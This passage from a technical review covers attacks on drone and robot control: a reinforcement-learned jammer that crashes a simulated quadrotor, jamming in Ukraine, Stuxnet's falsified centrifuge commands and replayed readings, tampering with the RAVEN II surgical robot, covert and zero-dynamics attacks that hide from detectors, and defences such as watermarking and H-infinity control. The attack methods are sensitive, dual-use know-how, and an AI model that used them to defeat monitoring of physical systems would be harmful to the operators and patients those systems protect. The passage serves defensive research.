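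The team compared the learned jammer with two simple ones. The periodic jammer blocked four steps at every other decision, whatever the machine was doing. The greedy jammer predicted whether the held command would make V rise in the next step and, if so, blocked for as long as it could.

The learned jammer crashed all four controllers on all three machines in every test episode, which neither simple jammer did. The periodic jammer crashed the pendulum's LQR controller in 3 per cent of episodes and the cart-pole's in none. Its bursts were so short that a controller updating at every step could recover between them.

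On the quadrotor, the average jamming time before a crash was as follows, counting only the episodes that ended in one:

| Quadrotor's controller | Average time between updates | Periodic jammer | Greedy jammer | Learned jammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 0.04 s | 1.994 s | 2.074 s | 0.755 s |
| Self-triggered, frequent updates | 0.108 s | 0.602 s | 1.558 s | 1.068 s |
| Self-triggered, medium | 0.206 s | 0.637 s | 1.846 s | 1.237 s |
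| Self-triggered, sparse updates | 0.257 s | 0.920 s | 1.830 s | 0.654 s |

The learned jammer's largest gain came against LQR, where the greedy rule took almost three times as long and succeeded in only 58 per cent of episodes. But against the self-triggered controllers with frequent and medium updates, the periodic jammer needed roughly half the jamming time of the learned one. Haroon and colleagues explain that the periodic jammer's timing happened to match the controllers' own. They also attribute the result to their reward function, which rewarded the learned jammer for any rise in V, even a tiny one near the resting state, and so encouraged wasteful jamming there. Results against these two controllers also varied widely between training runs.

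How much of the learned jammer's success comes from timing? Against LQR, the team's figures allow a comparison with the simple attacker that blocks one unbroken run from the start:

| Machine | Minimum from the bound | Unbroken run that crashes 95% | Learned jammer, average | Learned jammer, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 9 steps | 30 | 22.7 | 34 |
| Cart-pole | 3 steps | 30 | 21.9 | 35 |
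| Planar quadrotor | 5 steps | More than 80 | 18.9 | 31 |

The fair comparison is between the unbroken run and the 95th percentile. On the pendulum and the cart-pole, the learned jammer did slightly worse than switching the jammer on immediately and leaving it on, which is roughly the strategy it learned. Timing helped only on the quadrotor, where the learned jammer typically waited one step before starting and often split its jamming into two blocks.

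Haroon and colleagues attribute this to the quadrotor's crash limits. It crashes if it goes too far in tilt, sideways position or height, while each of the other machines has only one such limit. Having three ways to cause a crash gives a jammer more to gain from timing, and neither simple jammer exploits them. The stale correction in the worked example suggests another reason why waiting even one step could help. A jammer that starts at once freezes the motors' initial command, while one that waits a step can freeze an active correction, which then keeps turning the aircraft. Replaying the attacks with neutral commands in place of the frozen ones would test whether this contributed to the crashes.

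The team also retrained the jammer to attack the quadrotor's sparse controller, this time adding noise to the jammer's observations of the aircraft or hiding all the velocities. The jammer still made the quadrotor crash in every episode, after 0.47 to 0.68 seconds of jamming. Several of the noisy versions needed less jamming than the one with perfect information. Noise shouldn't help an attacker, so the original jammer had probably not found the best schedule, and the times in the table may overstate how much jamming an attack requires.

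These results all come from simulation, where the jammer blocked the link perfectly and instantly and was trained against the same controller it faced in the test. The attack is black-box because it needs no access to the controller's internals, but a real attacker would need a good simulator of the target or many aircraft to train on. The attack applies only to drones that receive their motor commands by radio, but it works fast enough that a failsafe that waited one second before acting would usually be too late for the quadrotor under LQR.

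### How much jamming a controller can tolerate

The jam-count bound concerns a single attack that ends in a crash, whereas earlier theory dealt with jamming that comes and goes indefinitely. In *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, De Persis and Tesi (2015) analysed a linear system whose actuators hold the last command they received while jamming cuts off both sensor readings and commands. They assumed nothing about the attacker's strategy except limits on how often jamming starts and how long it lasts, on average.

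The core of their argument is a race between recovery and growth. Suppose V shrinks at a rate of at least ω₁ while the link works and grows at a rate of at most ω₂ while it doesn't. If the link is down for a fraction f of the time, the logarithm of V changes at an average rate of at most

−ω₁(1 − f) + ω₂f

This is negative, so the machine recovers overall, if f is less than ω₁ / (ω₁ + ω₂).

A digital controller faces a further cost. When a burst of jamming ends, the controller doesn't know it until its next attempt to transmit, and the old command stays in force until then. Every burst therefore does damage for its own length plus a possible wait. The full condition for stability is

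Δ/τ + 1/T < ω₁ / (ω₁ + ω₂)

where 1/T is the fraction of time jammed, τ is the average time between the starts of bursts, and Δ is the longest wait between attempts during jamming. Many short bursts can thus do more harm than one long burst with the same total length. The remedy is cheap: a controller that notices jamming should try again more often. Their 2013 paper, which mostly assumed that transmission resumes the instant the jamming stops, needed a limit only on total duration.

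This may help explain why periodic jamming worked so well against the self-triggered controllers. They save radio traffic by waiting longer between updates, and according to this theory, short bursts of jamming do more harm when the waits are long. LQR, which tried again at every step, resisted the periodic jammer better on all three machines.

For an unstable system with two state variables and an LQR controller, De Persis and Tesi could guarantee stability only if jamming took up no more than about 3 per cent of the time. A different controller raised this limit to about 10 per cent. With that controller, the system stayed under control in a simulation with random disturbances and jamming about 42 per cent of the time. They conclude that the theoretical limit is very conservative. However, the simulated bursts had random lengths and timing, so the result doesn't show that the system would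 stay under control if an attacker jammed the link for the same share of the time but chose when to do it.

The theory also doesn't account for crashes. In the theory, the system can recover from an isolated burst of jamming of any fixed length, as long as the long-run average is low enough, because a linear system with unlimited actuators can return from any distance. A real drone can hit the ground before it recovers. Certifying a networked drone would therefore require results for both the long-run average and the worst single burst.

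An attacker who can jam all the time defeats any guarantee of stability for an unstable machine, so the radio system has to limit how often jamming succeeds. Yang and colleagues review the usual measures. A drone can transmit with more power, switch channels, point its antennas away from the jammer, filter out the interference or hide its signal in the background noise. A group of drones can also pass messages around the jammed area. None of these is certain to work on a fast-moving aircraft with limited power, particularly against a jammer that adapts too.

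### Battlefield jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made link jamming routine. In May 2023, the British institute RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing up to 10,000 drones a month, a figure that is often repeated. Mobility Engineering Technology's *What is Drone Jamming and How Can it Be Countered?* attributes these losses mainly to Russian jamming, but a maker of jam-resistant radios supplied that article.

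More recent accounts describe drones that lose contact with their pilots or go off course, as one would expect of aircraft that stabilise themselves. Laichter and Moroziuk report that jamming near Kyiv disrupts the navigation of Russian drones, making it harder for them to reach their targets. Secret showed them maps of the drones' flight paths bending away from his unit's position after it installed its equipment. Longer detours reduce a drone's effective range, so the jammer affects even drones it doesn't bring down.

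Secret's unit has also sent false commands while posing as the drone's operator. For a time, it could order a drone to disconnect and reconnect. The drone disconnected from its original controller, failed to find it again and fell to the ground because it had lost its link.

Jammers are also becoming small enough to issue widely. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Tiny UK-made device could become Ukraine’s next major weapon* that Ukraine is preparing to mass-produce a British-designed jammer the size of a tablet.

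A drone controlled through a fibre-optic link trails a thin cable as it flies, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones now account for 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Dragging a cable across a battlefield is a drawback, so the high share suggests that jamming had badly hampered radio-controlled drones.

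The cable can break, however. Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'* describes a fence-like device that Ukraine uses to snag and cut the cables of fibre-optic drones. Cutting the cable stops new commands from reaching the drone, as jamming does, but the link can't be restored. Failsafes that wait for the operator to reconnect are then useless, and the drone has to finish the flight on its own or come down.

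*Onboard autonomy* goes further by removing the need for outside commands. In many drones it covers only the end of the flight. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones into use in Ukraine"), reports that people still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. The drone can then still hit the target if the pilot's link fails close to it.

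Some drones depend even less on outside signals. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* cites the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov on two jamming zones over Kyiv. The zones block Shahed attack drones that rely on GPS or radio, but autonomous Shaheds still strike the city.

Such a drone still relies on cameras or other sensors, which an adversary can try to deceive. Malicious software or strong interference could also alter its commands in the flight computer's memory or on the wires to its motors. Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare analyst at RUSI, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary", because the other side will eventually develop a countermeasure.

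## Altered commands in Stuxnet and in a surgical robot

Even when a machine needs no radio link, malicious software can alter its commands on the computers that carry them. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that sent false speed settings to uranium centrifuges in Iran. In a laboratory, researchers made a surgical robot's arm jump by altering commands after they had passed a safety check. Both machines had sensors, so the two cases also bear on when sensor readings can reveal an altered command.

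### Centrifuge speeds that the control program never ordered

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a uranium gas in a thin-walled rotor about a thousand times a second. Each centrifuge at Iran's Natanz plant had its own motor, and a *frequency converter* set the motor's speed by controlling the frequency of its current. An industrial controller, a small computer that runs one control program in a loop, sent the converters the frequency to use.

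*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) analyzes the malware for the security company Symantec. After infecting a controller, Stuxnet collected data from the converters for about 13 days to confirm that the motors normally ran between 807 and 1,210 Hz. It then suspended the control program and commanded 1,410 Hz. Normal operation resumed 15 minutes later. After about 27 more days, Stuxnet commanded 2 Hz and then 1,064 Hz during a 50-minute episode, and the cycle began again.

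This is a replacement attack whose values match a physical weakness. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that the rotor wall would move at 443 metres per second at 1,410 Hz. The aluminium rotor can withstand about 440 to 450 metres per second.

The motors may never have reached the speeds that Stuxnet commanded. Albright and colleagues think 15 minutes may have been too short to reach 1,410 Hz, although the speeds reached might have been destructive anyway. They also think the slowdown may have lowered the frequency by less than 200 Hz before the attack ended. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) doubts that the first burst of speed wrecked the rotors, if only because the code does something different a month later. Slowing down is also risky, because a rotor can break whenever it passes through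 a speed at which it resonates.

An older version of Stuxnet attacked the gas pressure instead. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it was in circulation by November 2007 and closed valves in the plant. Langner explains that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out, so the pressure rose and strained the rotors. The control program kept running normally, but the malware sat between it and the plant's wiring, supplying false sensor values and discarding the program's commands to the valves. The executed actions were unrelated to the program's commands, and no reading the program received could have revealed this.

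### Why the displays looked normal

Langner found that Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before the pressure attack and replayed them in a loop during it. The replayed values reached the operators' screens and any automatic alarms that used the same data.

Accounts of the speed attack differ. Falliere and colleagues report that Stuxnet recorded the converters' normal frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner calls this a common misconception and argues that only the pressure attack used a recording. In his account, the speed attack didn't need one, because the monitoring software read rotor speeds from the controller's memory, which the suspended control program was no longer updating. The display would have kept showing the last speeds from before the attack, and these would have looked normal because rotors usually run at a constant speed.

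The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Falliere and colleagues place the playback in software between the controller and the display, while Langner describes what happened inside the controller, and Stuxnet could have used both mechanisms. Either way, an operator would have seen normal speeds. But it isn't certain that anyone at Natanz was watching rotor speeds on the monitoring software that Stuxnet targeted.

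Langner points out that the staff could have noticed the attack by ear. A group of 164 centrifuges audibly changes pitch when it slows down and speeds up again, and this sound reached the staff without passing through an infected controller. However, workers in the hall may have been wearing ear protection.

### What happened to the centrifuges

Stuxnet's code shows what its creators wanted to do and points fairly clearly to Natanz as the target. In mid-2008, before Stuxnet is thought to have arrived, an official who followed Iran's programme told Albright's institute that the plant's centrifuges had a nominal frequency of 1,064 Hz. Stuxnet returned the motors to exactly that frequency.

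The evidence of damage is weaker. Albright and colleagues report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency said that up to 10 per cent of these machines broke each year even without sabotage. With 8,692 installed at the peak, that would be up to about 870 a year, so losing 1,000 in a few months was unusual. Most of the visible trouble was in one section of the plant. A batch of badly made centrifuges could also explain this, but not why they ran for so long before failing.

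Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" but could not confirm that Natanz used either of the two makes of converter that the malware looked for. Langner says nobody outside knows how many controllers it infected. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted that malicious software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", but did not name Stuxnet.

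Even if Stuxnet broke the centrifuges, it may not have slowed enrichment much. Production of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010. In a February 2011 update quoted in the newspaper Dawn, Albright's team concluded that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion but not the build-up of enriched uranium. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that the evidence of any impact is "circumstantial and inconclusive" and that the 2009 version may even have benefited Iran on balance. Stuxnet is therefore better evidence that software can replace a machine's commands and hide the change than of how much damage this does.

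### A surgical command altered after its safety check

The evidence is much more direct for RAVEN II, a research robot with two cable-driven arms that a surgeon steers from a console. Its control software converts the surgeon's movements into motor torques and sends a new set of commands every millisecond, after a safety check compares the set with fixed limits. An interface board then passes the commands to the motor controllers without verifying that they haven't changed since the safety check.

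In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (2016), Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues placed malware between the check and the board. They assumed the attacker had already broken into the hospital's network and the robot's computer. The malware waited until the robot was running with its brakes off, then changed the torque values while keeping the messages in their normal format. Each change took a few millionths of a second, too little to disturb the control loop.

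The attack made the arms of the real robot jump and forced it into an emergency stop. Such a jump can cover a few millimetres within a few milliseconds. In a few cases, the jump broke an arm's cables. No patient was involved, but a jump could tear tissue if the instruments were inside a body. If the malware reloaded at every restart, the robot would keep stopping and the surgical team could not use it.

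Security engineers call this kind of weakness a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. A check shows only that a command is safe at the moment of checking. If other software can change the command afterward, the motors may receive one that was never checked. Stricter limits on RAVEN II's torques would not have helped, because the altered values never went through the check.

The robot's backup, a separate safety processor, had the same gap. It halts the robot if it stops receiving a regular "alive" signal from the control software, which withholds the signal when it detects an unsafe command. In this attack, the software detected nothing wrong before the arm moved, so it kept sending the signal.

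Moving the check closer to the motors shortens the gap between checking a command and executing it. Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend checking just before execution, so that an attacker would have to compromise the hardware controllers, which are harder to reach than the software. They are less hopeful about encrypting the messages, because encryption could slow the control loop and might still leave a moment when malware can change the command.

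An attacker can also change the result of a safety routine. Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Glitch in the Sky*, caused brief voltage faults in a development board running failsafe code from the PX4 autopilot, and the code often returned "no action" in response to a lost radio link or a low battery. When they manually set that result in a flight simulator, the drone hovered instead of flying home after losing its link or reaching a critical battery level, but it still landed when the battery reached the emergency level. They did not test the faults on a flying drone, and an attacker would first have to hide a device inside the flight controller's housing.

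### Predicting the jump before it happens

Another weakness of RAVEN II's safety check was that it compared each command with a fixed limit, regardless of what the arm was doing. The same torque can be harmless in one position and cause a jump in another. Alemzadeh and colleagues built a detector that uses the arm's current state and the proposed command to predict the next positions and speeds of the motors and joints. It raises an alarm if the predicted movement looks like a jump of more than 1 mm within one or two milliseconds.

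To keep the calculation fast, the team modelled only three of the seven joints, the ones that do most to position the instrument. They set the alarm limits from 600 normal runs of the model. The alarm sounds only if motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed are all abnormal, which reduces false alarms. Each prediction took 0.011 milliseconds on average, about 1 per cent of the time available in each cycle.

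The team tested the detector in 3,286 simulated runs, in which they altered either the surgeon's input after the software had received it or the motor torques after the safety check:

| Altered signal | Method | Accuracy | Unsafe cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's input | Predictive model | 88.0% | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| Surgeon's input | RAVEN II's own checks | 84.6% | 53.3% | 7.7% |
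| Motor torque | Predictive model | 92.0% | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| Motor torque | RAVEN II's own checks | 90.7% | 81.0% | 4.6% |

The team's main result is an average accuracy of 90 per cent, but for altered torques the model is barely more accurate than the robot's own checks. It detects almost every dangerous case before the arm moves, but raises more than twice as many false alarms as those checks. In an operating theatre, each false alarm could stop the robot in the middle of a procedure. An alternative to stopping the robot is to hold the arm in its last safe position, and researchers working on drones later trained monitors that repair the command.

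In the simulations, small torque errors had no effect on the robot unless they lasted more than 64 milliseconds, because the feedback loop corrected shorter ones. Larger errors could cause a jump within 2 to 16 milliseconds, sometimes without triggering the robot's checks.

The detector ran on the same desktop computer as the control software, so malware could presumably alter a command after the detector's prediction, just as it could after the original check. The team would prefer to run the detector on the interface board, but the board's simple 8-bit processor may be too slow. They suggest using separate, trusted hardware.

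### How small a change sensors can reveal

A detector can also wait until the arm has moved and monitor the residual, which is the difference between predicted and measured motion. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) asked how large a false movement has to be before the residual separates it from normal operation. They added attacks to recordings from a real RAVEN II and used a model of the servos to estimate how the arm would have responded to the altered commands.

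One comparison checks whether the arm moved as the motor torque implies, and the other checks whether it went where the controller commanded. The table gives the smallest deviation at the instrument's tip that each comparison could distinguish. A deviation counts as distinguishable if a randomly chosen stretch of tampered data scores higher than a clean one at least 90 per cent of the time.

| Altered signal | Torque against motion | Requested against reported position |
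|---|---|---|
| Desired position | Not detected | 2.85 mm |
| Motor torque | Not detected | 0.53 mm |
| Reported joint position | 0.81 mm | 1.35 mm |

Zhang and colleagues take 1 mm as the largest deviation that surgery can tolerate, so even the two comparisons together miss some dangerous changes to the desired position. The servo moves the arm to the false position, and the desired and actual positions differ only until the arm catches up, so a better servo makes this attack harder to detect.

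The torque comparison misses altered torques for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues assume that the log records the torque the motors executed, and the arm's motion matches that torque. A residual can reveal the change only if it is computed from the intended command.

These figures also make the detectors look better than they are, because they don't count false alarms. A monitor that judges 227 milliseconds of data at a time makes 15,850 decisions an hour. If one in a thousand attack-free stretches of data triggered an alarm, the surgical team would face about 16 false alarms an hour. Zhang and colleagues also trained a neural network that could detect a sudden false reading of only 0.14 mm by the 90 per cent standard, but they found no alarm threshold that gave an acceptable false-alarm rate.

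Slow changes are even harder to detect. According to the team's calculation, the network cannot detect a reported joint angle that drifts by less than about 0.77 degrees a second, because the angle changes too little within one stretch of data. A drift of 0.7 degrees a second would put the reading off by 7 degrees after ten seconds.

### Covert attacks

An attacker who can change both commands and readings doesn't have to stay below a detector's threshold. In 2011 the control engineer Roy Smith described a *covert attack*, in which the attacker alters a command, uses a model of the plant to calculate the effect on each reading, and subtracts that effect. In a linear plant, the effects of different inputs add up, so the subtraction leaves the readings the policy would have received without the attack.

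The earlier unstable plant, x_next = 1.2x + u, illustrates how much this adds. With the policy u = −0.7x, a constant bias of 0.1 on every command pushed x to 0.2 and no further, because the policy pushed back. A covert attacker adds the same bias and calculates its effect, D, from

D_next = 1.2D + 0.1

The attacker then reports x − D in place of x. The reported value halves at every step, as it should, so the policy doesn't correct for D. D grows through 0.1, 0.22 and 0.364, and the real x passes 1 after seven steps, so a bias that was harmless without the false reports now causes a crash.

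The attacker needs an accurate model of the plant and access to every reading that the attack would change, but doesn't need to know the policy. Stuxnet falsified readings more crudely, by replaying recorded ones. This required no model, but a recording is only convincing while the plant is supposed to be in a steady state.

To catch slow drift on RAVEN II, Zhang and colleagues compared readings from an external sensor on one joint with those from two motors that share its cable. This test detected discrepancies as small as 0.65 mm. But an attacker who changed both measurements in the right proportion left the residual unchanged. An estimate of that proportion within 10 per cent was enough to evade detection, and the attacker could get it from a public dataset.

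### Zero-dynamics attacks

Some plants allow an attacker to stay hidden without touching the sensors at all. Take a plant with a measured quantity y and another quantity, h, that no sensor measures:

y_next = u + h + a

h_next = 1.5h + y

Here u is the policy's command and a is the attacker's change to it. Without an attack, the policy can work out h, because h is the part of y_next that doesn't come from the command. Suppose y = 0 and h = 0.01, and the policy initially assumes h = 0. It can calculate h from the first reading, and the rule u = −1.5y − 3.25h then brings both y and h to zero by the third step.

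Now let the attacker set a = −h. The two terms cancel, leaving y_next = u. The policy measures y = 0, infers that h is also zero, and commands u = 0. The next reading is zero again, exactly as the model predicts, so the residual is zero too. Meanwhile h grows by half at every step:

| Step | Attacker's change, a | Measured y | Hidden h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 3 | −0.034 | 0 | 0.034 |
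| 6 | −0.114 | 0 | 0.114 |
| 9 | −0.384 | 0 | 0.384 |
| 12 | −1.297 | 0 | 1.297 |

Control theorists call this a *zero-dynamics attack*, because the plant keeps changing while its measured output stays at zero. André Teixeira, Fabio Pasqualetti and their respective co-authors analysed when linear systems permit such attacks. An attack is undetectable in Pasqualetti's sense if the plant could have produced the same readings without it. The readings above match those of a plant at rest, so a more sensitive detector with the same data would not help.

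The danger depends on the factor 1.5. If it were 0.5, the same attack would still be invisible, but h would shrink towards zero and do no harm. The attack also needs a starting disturbance, because a is zero when h is exactly zero. The attacker has to wait for a small disturbance or cause one, which may show up briefly in y but could be lost among ordinary sensor noise.

No sensor measures h, so the attacker normally has to calculate it from the plant's equations and a good estimate of its starting value. The attacker doesn't need to know the policy. Errors in the model show up in y and tend to grow. An attacker who thinks the factor is 1.45 will leave a discrepancy of only 0.0005 in the second reading, but h soon grows faster than the corrections meant to cancel it.

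A limit on the size of each change also ends the disguise. If a can't exceed 0.1 in either direction, the attacker can cancel h for only six steps. By then h is 0.114, and the part the attacker can't cancel begins to appear in y.

### Exposing a hidden attack

*An extra sensor* that measures h, with an alarm threshold of 0.05, would detect the attack at step 4. Its readings need to reach the operators through a channel the attacker can't alter, or the attack can become a covert one.

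*Changing the plant's dynamics* makes the attacker's model wrong. Suppose the operators secretly alter the equipment so that h grows by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.5. After one step h is 0.013, but the attacker cancels 0.015, so the next reading is −0.002 instead of zero. The error grows from there. This works only while the change remains secret, and many machines have no convenient way to change how they respond.

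A *secret test signal* is a small random variation that the operators add to the commands. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed it as a defence against replayed readings. The real plant responds to the signal, but an old recording can't contain a response to a signal that was only just chosen. A suitable signal should therefore have exposed Stuxnet's 21-second loop, provided that the readings were compared with the signal outside the infected controller. The added variation keeps the plant from running quite as smoothly as it could.

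The test signal is less dependable against the other attacks. In the example, a pulse in the command appears in y at the next step and normally returns through h two steps later. If an attacker somehow measures h and cancels all of it, this echo disappears too, and its absence reveals the attack. But an attacker who calculates only the growth of the original 0.01 leaves the echo intact, so the readings look normal. A covert attacker likewise subtracts only the effect of the attack, so the response to the test signal remains in the readings.

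## Robust control of a small aircraft under actuator attack

In *Detection and mitigation of actuator attacks on small unmanned aircraft systems*, Muniraj and Farhood (2019) added a secret test signal to the commands of a real aeroplane and checked from its motion whether the control surfaces had responded. They also designed an estimator that calculates how far an attacker has shifted each command, and a servo signal that is harder to overwrite. The aircraft used an H-infinity controller, which is designed to limit the harm from the worst possible disturbance. The theory behind this controller helps to identify which altered commands good control can compensate for.

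The aircraft had a wingspan of 2.39 m and a mass of 5.71 kg, similar to those of the Cessna in the radio experiments. Servos moved its elevator, ailerons and rudder, and an electric motor turned the propeller. No sensor measured the angles of the control surfaces, so only the aircraft's motion could reveal an altered command. The aircraft had no spare actuators, so it could crash if one was lost.

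Muniraj and Farhood altered commands in five ways. They froze a command at one value, or added a random signal, a sine wave, a constant bias or an error that grew steadily from zero. In flight, the autopilot's software made these changes on one channel at a time for four seconds each, with pauses for the aircraft to recover. The flights therefore tested the effects of altered commands, without any radio interference.

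### A test signal in every command

The test signal, or *watermark*, was a small wobble that the autopilot added to all four commands. Each command wobbled at its own pair of frequencies, so that the aircraft's responses didn't overlap. The detector checked for the elevator's wobble in the vertical acceleration, the rudder's in the sideways acceleration, the throttle's in the forward acceleration and the ailerons' in the roll acceleration. If it found too little of a wobble, it reported an attack on that command. The autopilot picked one of ten sets of watermarks at random every four seconds, to keep an attacker from predicting the next set. In simulation, the watermarks increased the largest average path error by only about 2 per cent.

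| Attack | Watermark, simulated | Watermark, in flight | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen command | 99.4% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Random signal | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Sine wave | 83.7% | 75% | 100% |
| Steadily growing error | 60.4% | 70% | 100% |
| Constant bias | Not detectable | Not detectable | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.42% | 0.85% | 5.6–15.3% in flight, depending on channel |

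An attack that freezes a control surface is easy to detect because the surface stops wobbling. A constant bias shifts the surface to a different angle, but the surface still wobbles around that angle, so the attack goes undetected. Slowly growing errors are often missed for much the same reason.

The watermark detector is also slow, because it needs four seconds of data for each decision. In Dayanıklı's Block flight, an aircraft of similar size rolled nearly upside down in 2.4 seconds with its ailerons locked. The detector would probably have recognised that attack, but too late to prevent the roll. If it makes one decision every four seconds, a false-alarm rate of 0.85 per cent means about eight false alarms an hour.

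### Estimating the size of an attack

The estimator is an *unknown-input observer*. It predicts the aircraft's motion from aerodynamic equations, compares the prediction with the sensor readings, and infers which unknown inputs would explain the difference. Wind also pushes an aircraft off its predicted path, so the estimator solves for the three components of the steady wind as well as the change to each of the four commands.

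The estimator-based detector caught every attack, including constant biases, and didn't have to wait four seconds. But it depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. In simulations with an exact aerodynamic model, false-alarm rates ranged from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent across the four channels. When Muniraj and Farhood introduced errors into the aerodynamics, the rates rose to between 7 and 18 per cent, and they were nearly as high in flight. A detector that wrongly reports an attack on the rudder 15 per cent of the time can't be used to trigger an automatic response.

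An autopilot could in principle subtract the estimated attack from its next command, though the team did not test this. The estimates were off by up to 0.2 ms of pulse length, half the 0.4 ms between centre and full deflection on these servos, so a correction based on a bad estimate could disturb the aircraft considerably.

### Checking the motor signals directly

Both of these detectors can catch an attack only after the aircraft moves in response. ConFIDe, a detector designed by Asif, Mohammad, Rahman and colleagues at Florida International University, instead reads the pulses sent to a quadcopter's motors. It is meant mainly to detect *hardware Trojans*, malicious circuits hidden in a component before the buyer receives it. Such a circuit can stay inactive during test flights and start altering pulses later.

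ConFIDe uses a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs the four motor signals and 33 measurements from the flight controller. The network was trained only on attack-free flights. If a motor signal doesn't fit the rest of the flight data, the reconstruction error tends to be larger, and a large enough error raises an alarm.

The team tested it on recorded flight data in which they had altered a quarter of the samples. The published scores imply that it raised a false alarm on 7.6 per cent of normal samples. The share of altered samples it caught depended on which motors the attack affected:

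| Motors with altered signals | Altered samples detected |
|---|---|
| One motor | 51–85% |
| Motors 1 and 2 | 36% |
| Any other pair | 81–94% |
| Three motors | 83–96% |
| All four | 93% |

In a bench test on a real quadcopter with its propellers removed, ConFIDe correctly classified all 20 altered samples and all 10 normal ones. However, even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 7.6 per cent would have a 45 per cent chance of classifying all ten normal samples correctly. In a separate simulation, ConFIDe caught 30 of 31 altered samples and raised no false alarms on 94 normal ones.

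ConFIDe took about 2.6 ms per decision on a laptop processor, much less than the watermark detector. It can't catch changes made further along the wire than where it reads the pulses, and it doesn't repair the signals it rejects. Asif and colleagues suggest triggering a failsafe instead, and prefer false alarms to missed attacks because a needless return to base does less harm than a hijacked drone. But with one false alarm in every 13 normal samples, the drone might seldom finish a mission.

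A related detector reads only the motor signals. In *Secured UAV Navigation*, Alva, Martinez Moreno and colleagues tested it on GPS spoofing and jamming, using a real flight controller connected to a simulated aircraft. These are observation attacks, so the motor signals were the ones the controller intended, and the test doesn't show whether the method could detect altered signals. The three algorithms tested classified 75.9, 74.2 and 71.6 per cent of samples correctly. About 81 per cent of the team's samples were normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score higher than all three if the test data had the same mix.

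### Pulses at unpredictable times

Muniraj and Farhood's remaining defence tries to stop the attack from working. They assume the attacker's interference can shorten the pulses sent to a servo but not lengthen them. To set the servo's angle precisely, the attacker has to time the interference to the pulses, which is easy when they come at regular intervals.

The team therefore varied the intervals between pulses in a sequence that looks random to an outsider, so that most of the attacker's interference comes at the wrong moment. The autopilot and a small processor added at the servo both generate this sequence from a shared secret starting number. The processor reads the irregular pulses, limits how fast the command may change, and sends ordinary regular pulses to the servo.

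In simulation, the team applied each combination of attack type and strength a thousand times. The command the processor read stayed within 0.1 ms of the one the autopilot had sent. They also built a bench prototype from two small circuit boards, one of which produced the attack in software, but did not fly it.

The simulated attacker interfered at regular intervals. Muniraj and Farhood argue that irregular interference would take more energy, and report that it was less effective in preliminary tests. But they did not test an attack like Dayanıklı's Full Control, which doesn't need regular timing. The short wire between the added processor and the servo still carries regular pulses, so the processor needs to be very close to the servo. They list a compact servo with the processor attached as future work.

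The defence leaves small errors in the commands, and the flight controller has to cope with them.

### Control as a game against the worst disturbance

Ordinary optimal control, such as the linear quadratic regulator in the jamming experiments, minimises a cost without planning for an opponent. *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems* (Başar and Bernhard, 1995) treats control as a game in which the controller minimises a cost and the disturbance maximises it. Such games first appeared in work on pursuit and evasion, and researchers later adapted this one to train policies.

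Let w be the disturbance and z the list of quantities that the designer wants to keep small, usually the machine's deviations and the size of its commands. The *energy* of a signal is its square added up over time. An H-infinity controller guarantees that, if the machine starts at rest,

∫ z² dt ≤ γ² ∫ w² dt

for every disturbance with finite energy. The energy of the output is at most γ² times the energy of the disturbance, so γ is a limit on how strongly any disturbance can be amplified. A smaller γ is a stronger guarantee.

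It is hard to find the controller with the smallest possible γ directly. Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, explains that the tractable approach is to pick a value of γ and ask whether any controller can achieve it. The designer can then lower γ until the answer is no. For each value, the two players compete over the score

∫ (z² − γ²w²) dt

The second term lowers the score as the disturbance's energy grows. The guarantee holds if the controller can keep the final score at or below zero for any disturbance.

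The theory also covers disturbances in the sensor readings. The controller then has to estimate the machine's state, and it uses a worst-case state instead of the most likely one that an ordinary estimator would use.

### One unstable plant, two controllers

A plant with a single state shows what the guarantee costs. Let

dx/dt = x + u + w

where x is the deviation, u the command and w the attacker's addition to it. Left alone, x grows about 2.7-fold in each unit of time. The designer wants to keep x² + u² small, so z consists of x and u.

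Stan (2009), in *H∞ optimal control*, derives the controller by completing squares. For this plant, take V = Xx², where X is a positive number still to be chosen. V changes at the rate 2Xx(x + u + w), and rearranging the terms gives

dV/dt + x² + u² − γ²w² = (1 + 2X − X² + X²/γ²)x² + (u + Xx)² − γ²(w − Xx/γ²)²

We choose X so that the first bracket is zero, and set u = −Xx so that the next term vanishes. The right-hand side then can't be positive, whatever w is. V starts at zero when x does and can't become negative, so the score can't end above zero, which proves the guarantee.

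The last term also gives the opponent's best strategy, w = Xx/γ². This strategy pushes x further in the direction it has already strayed from zero, and pushes harder the further it has strayed.

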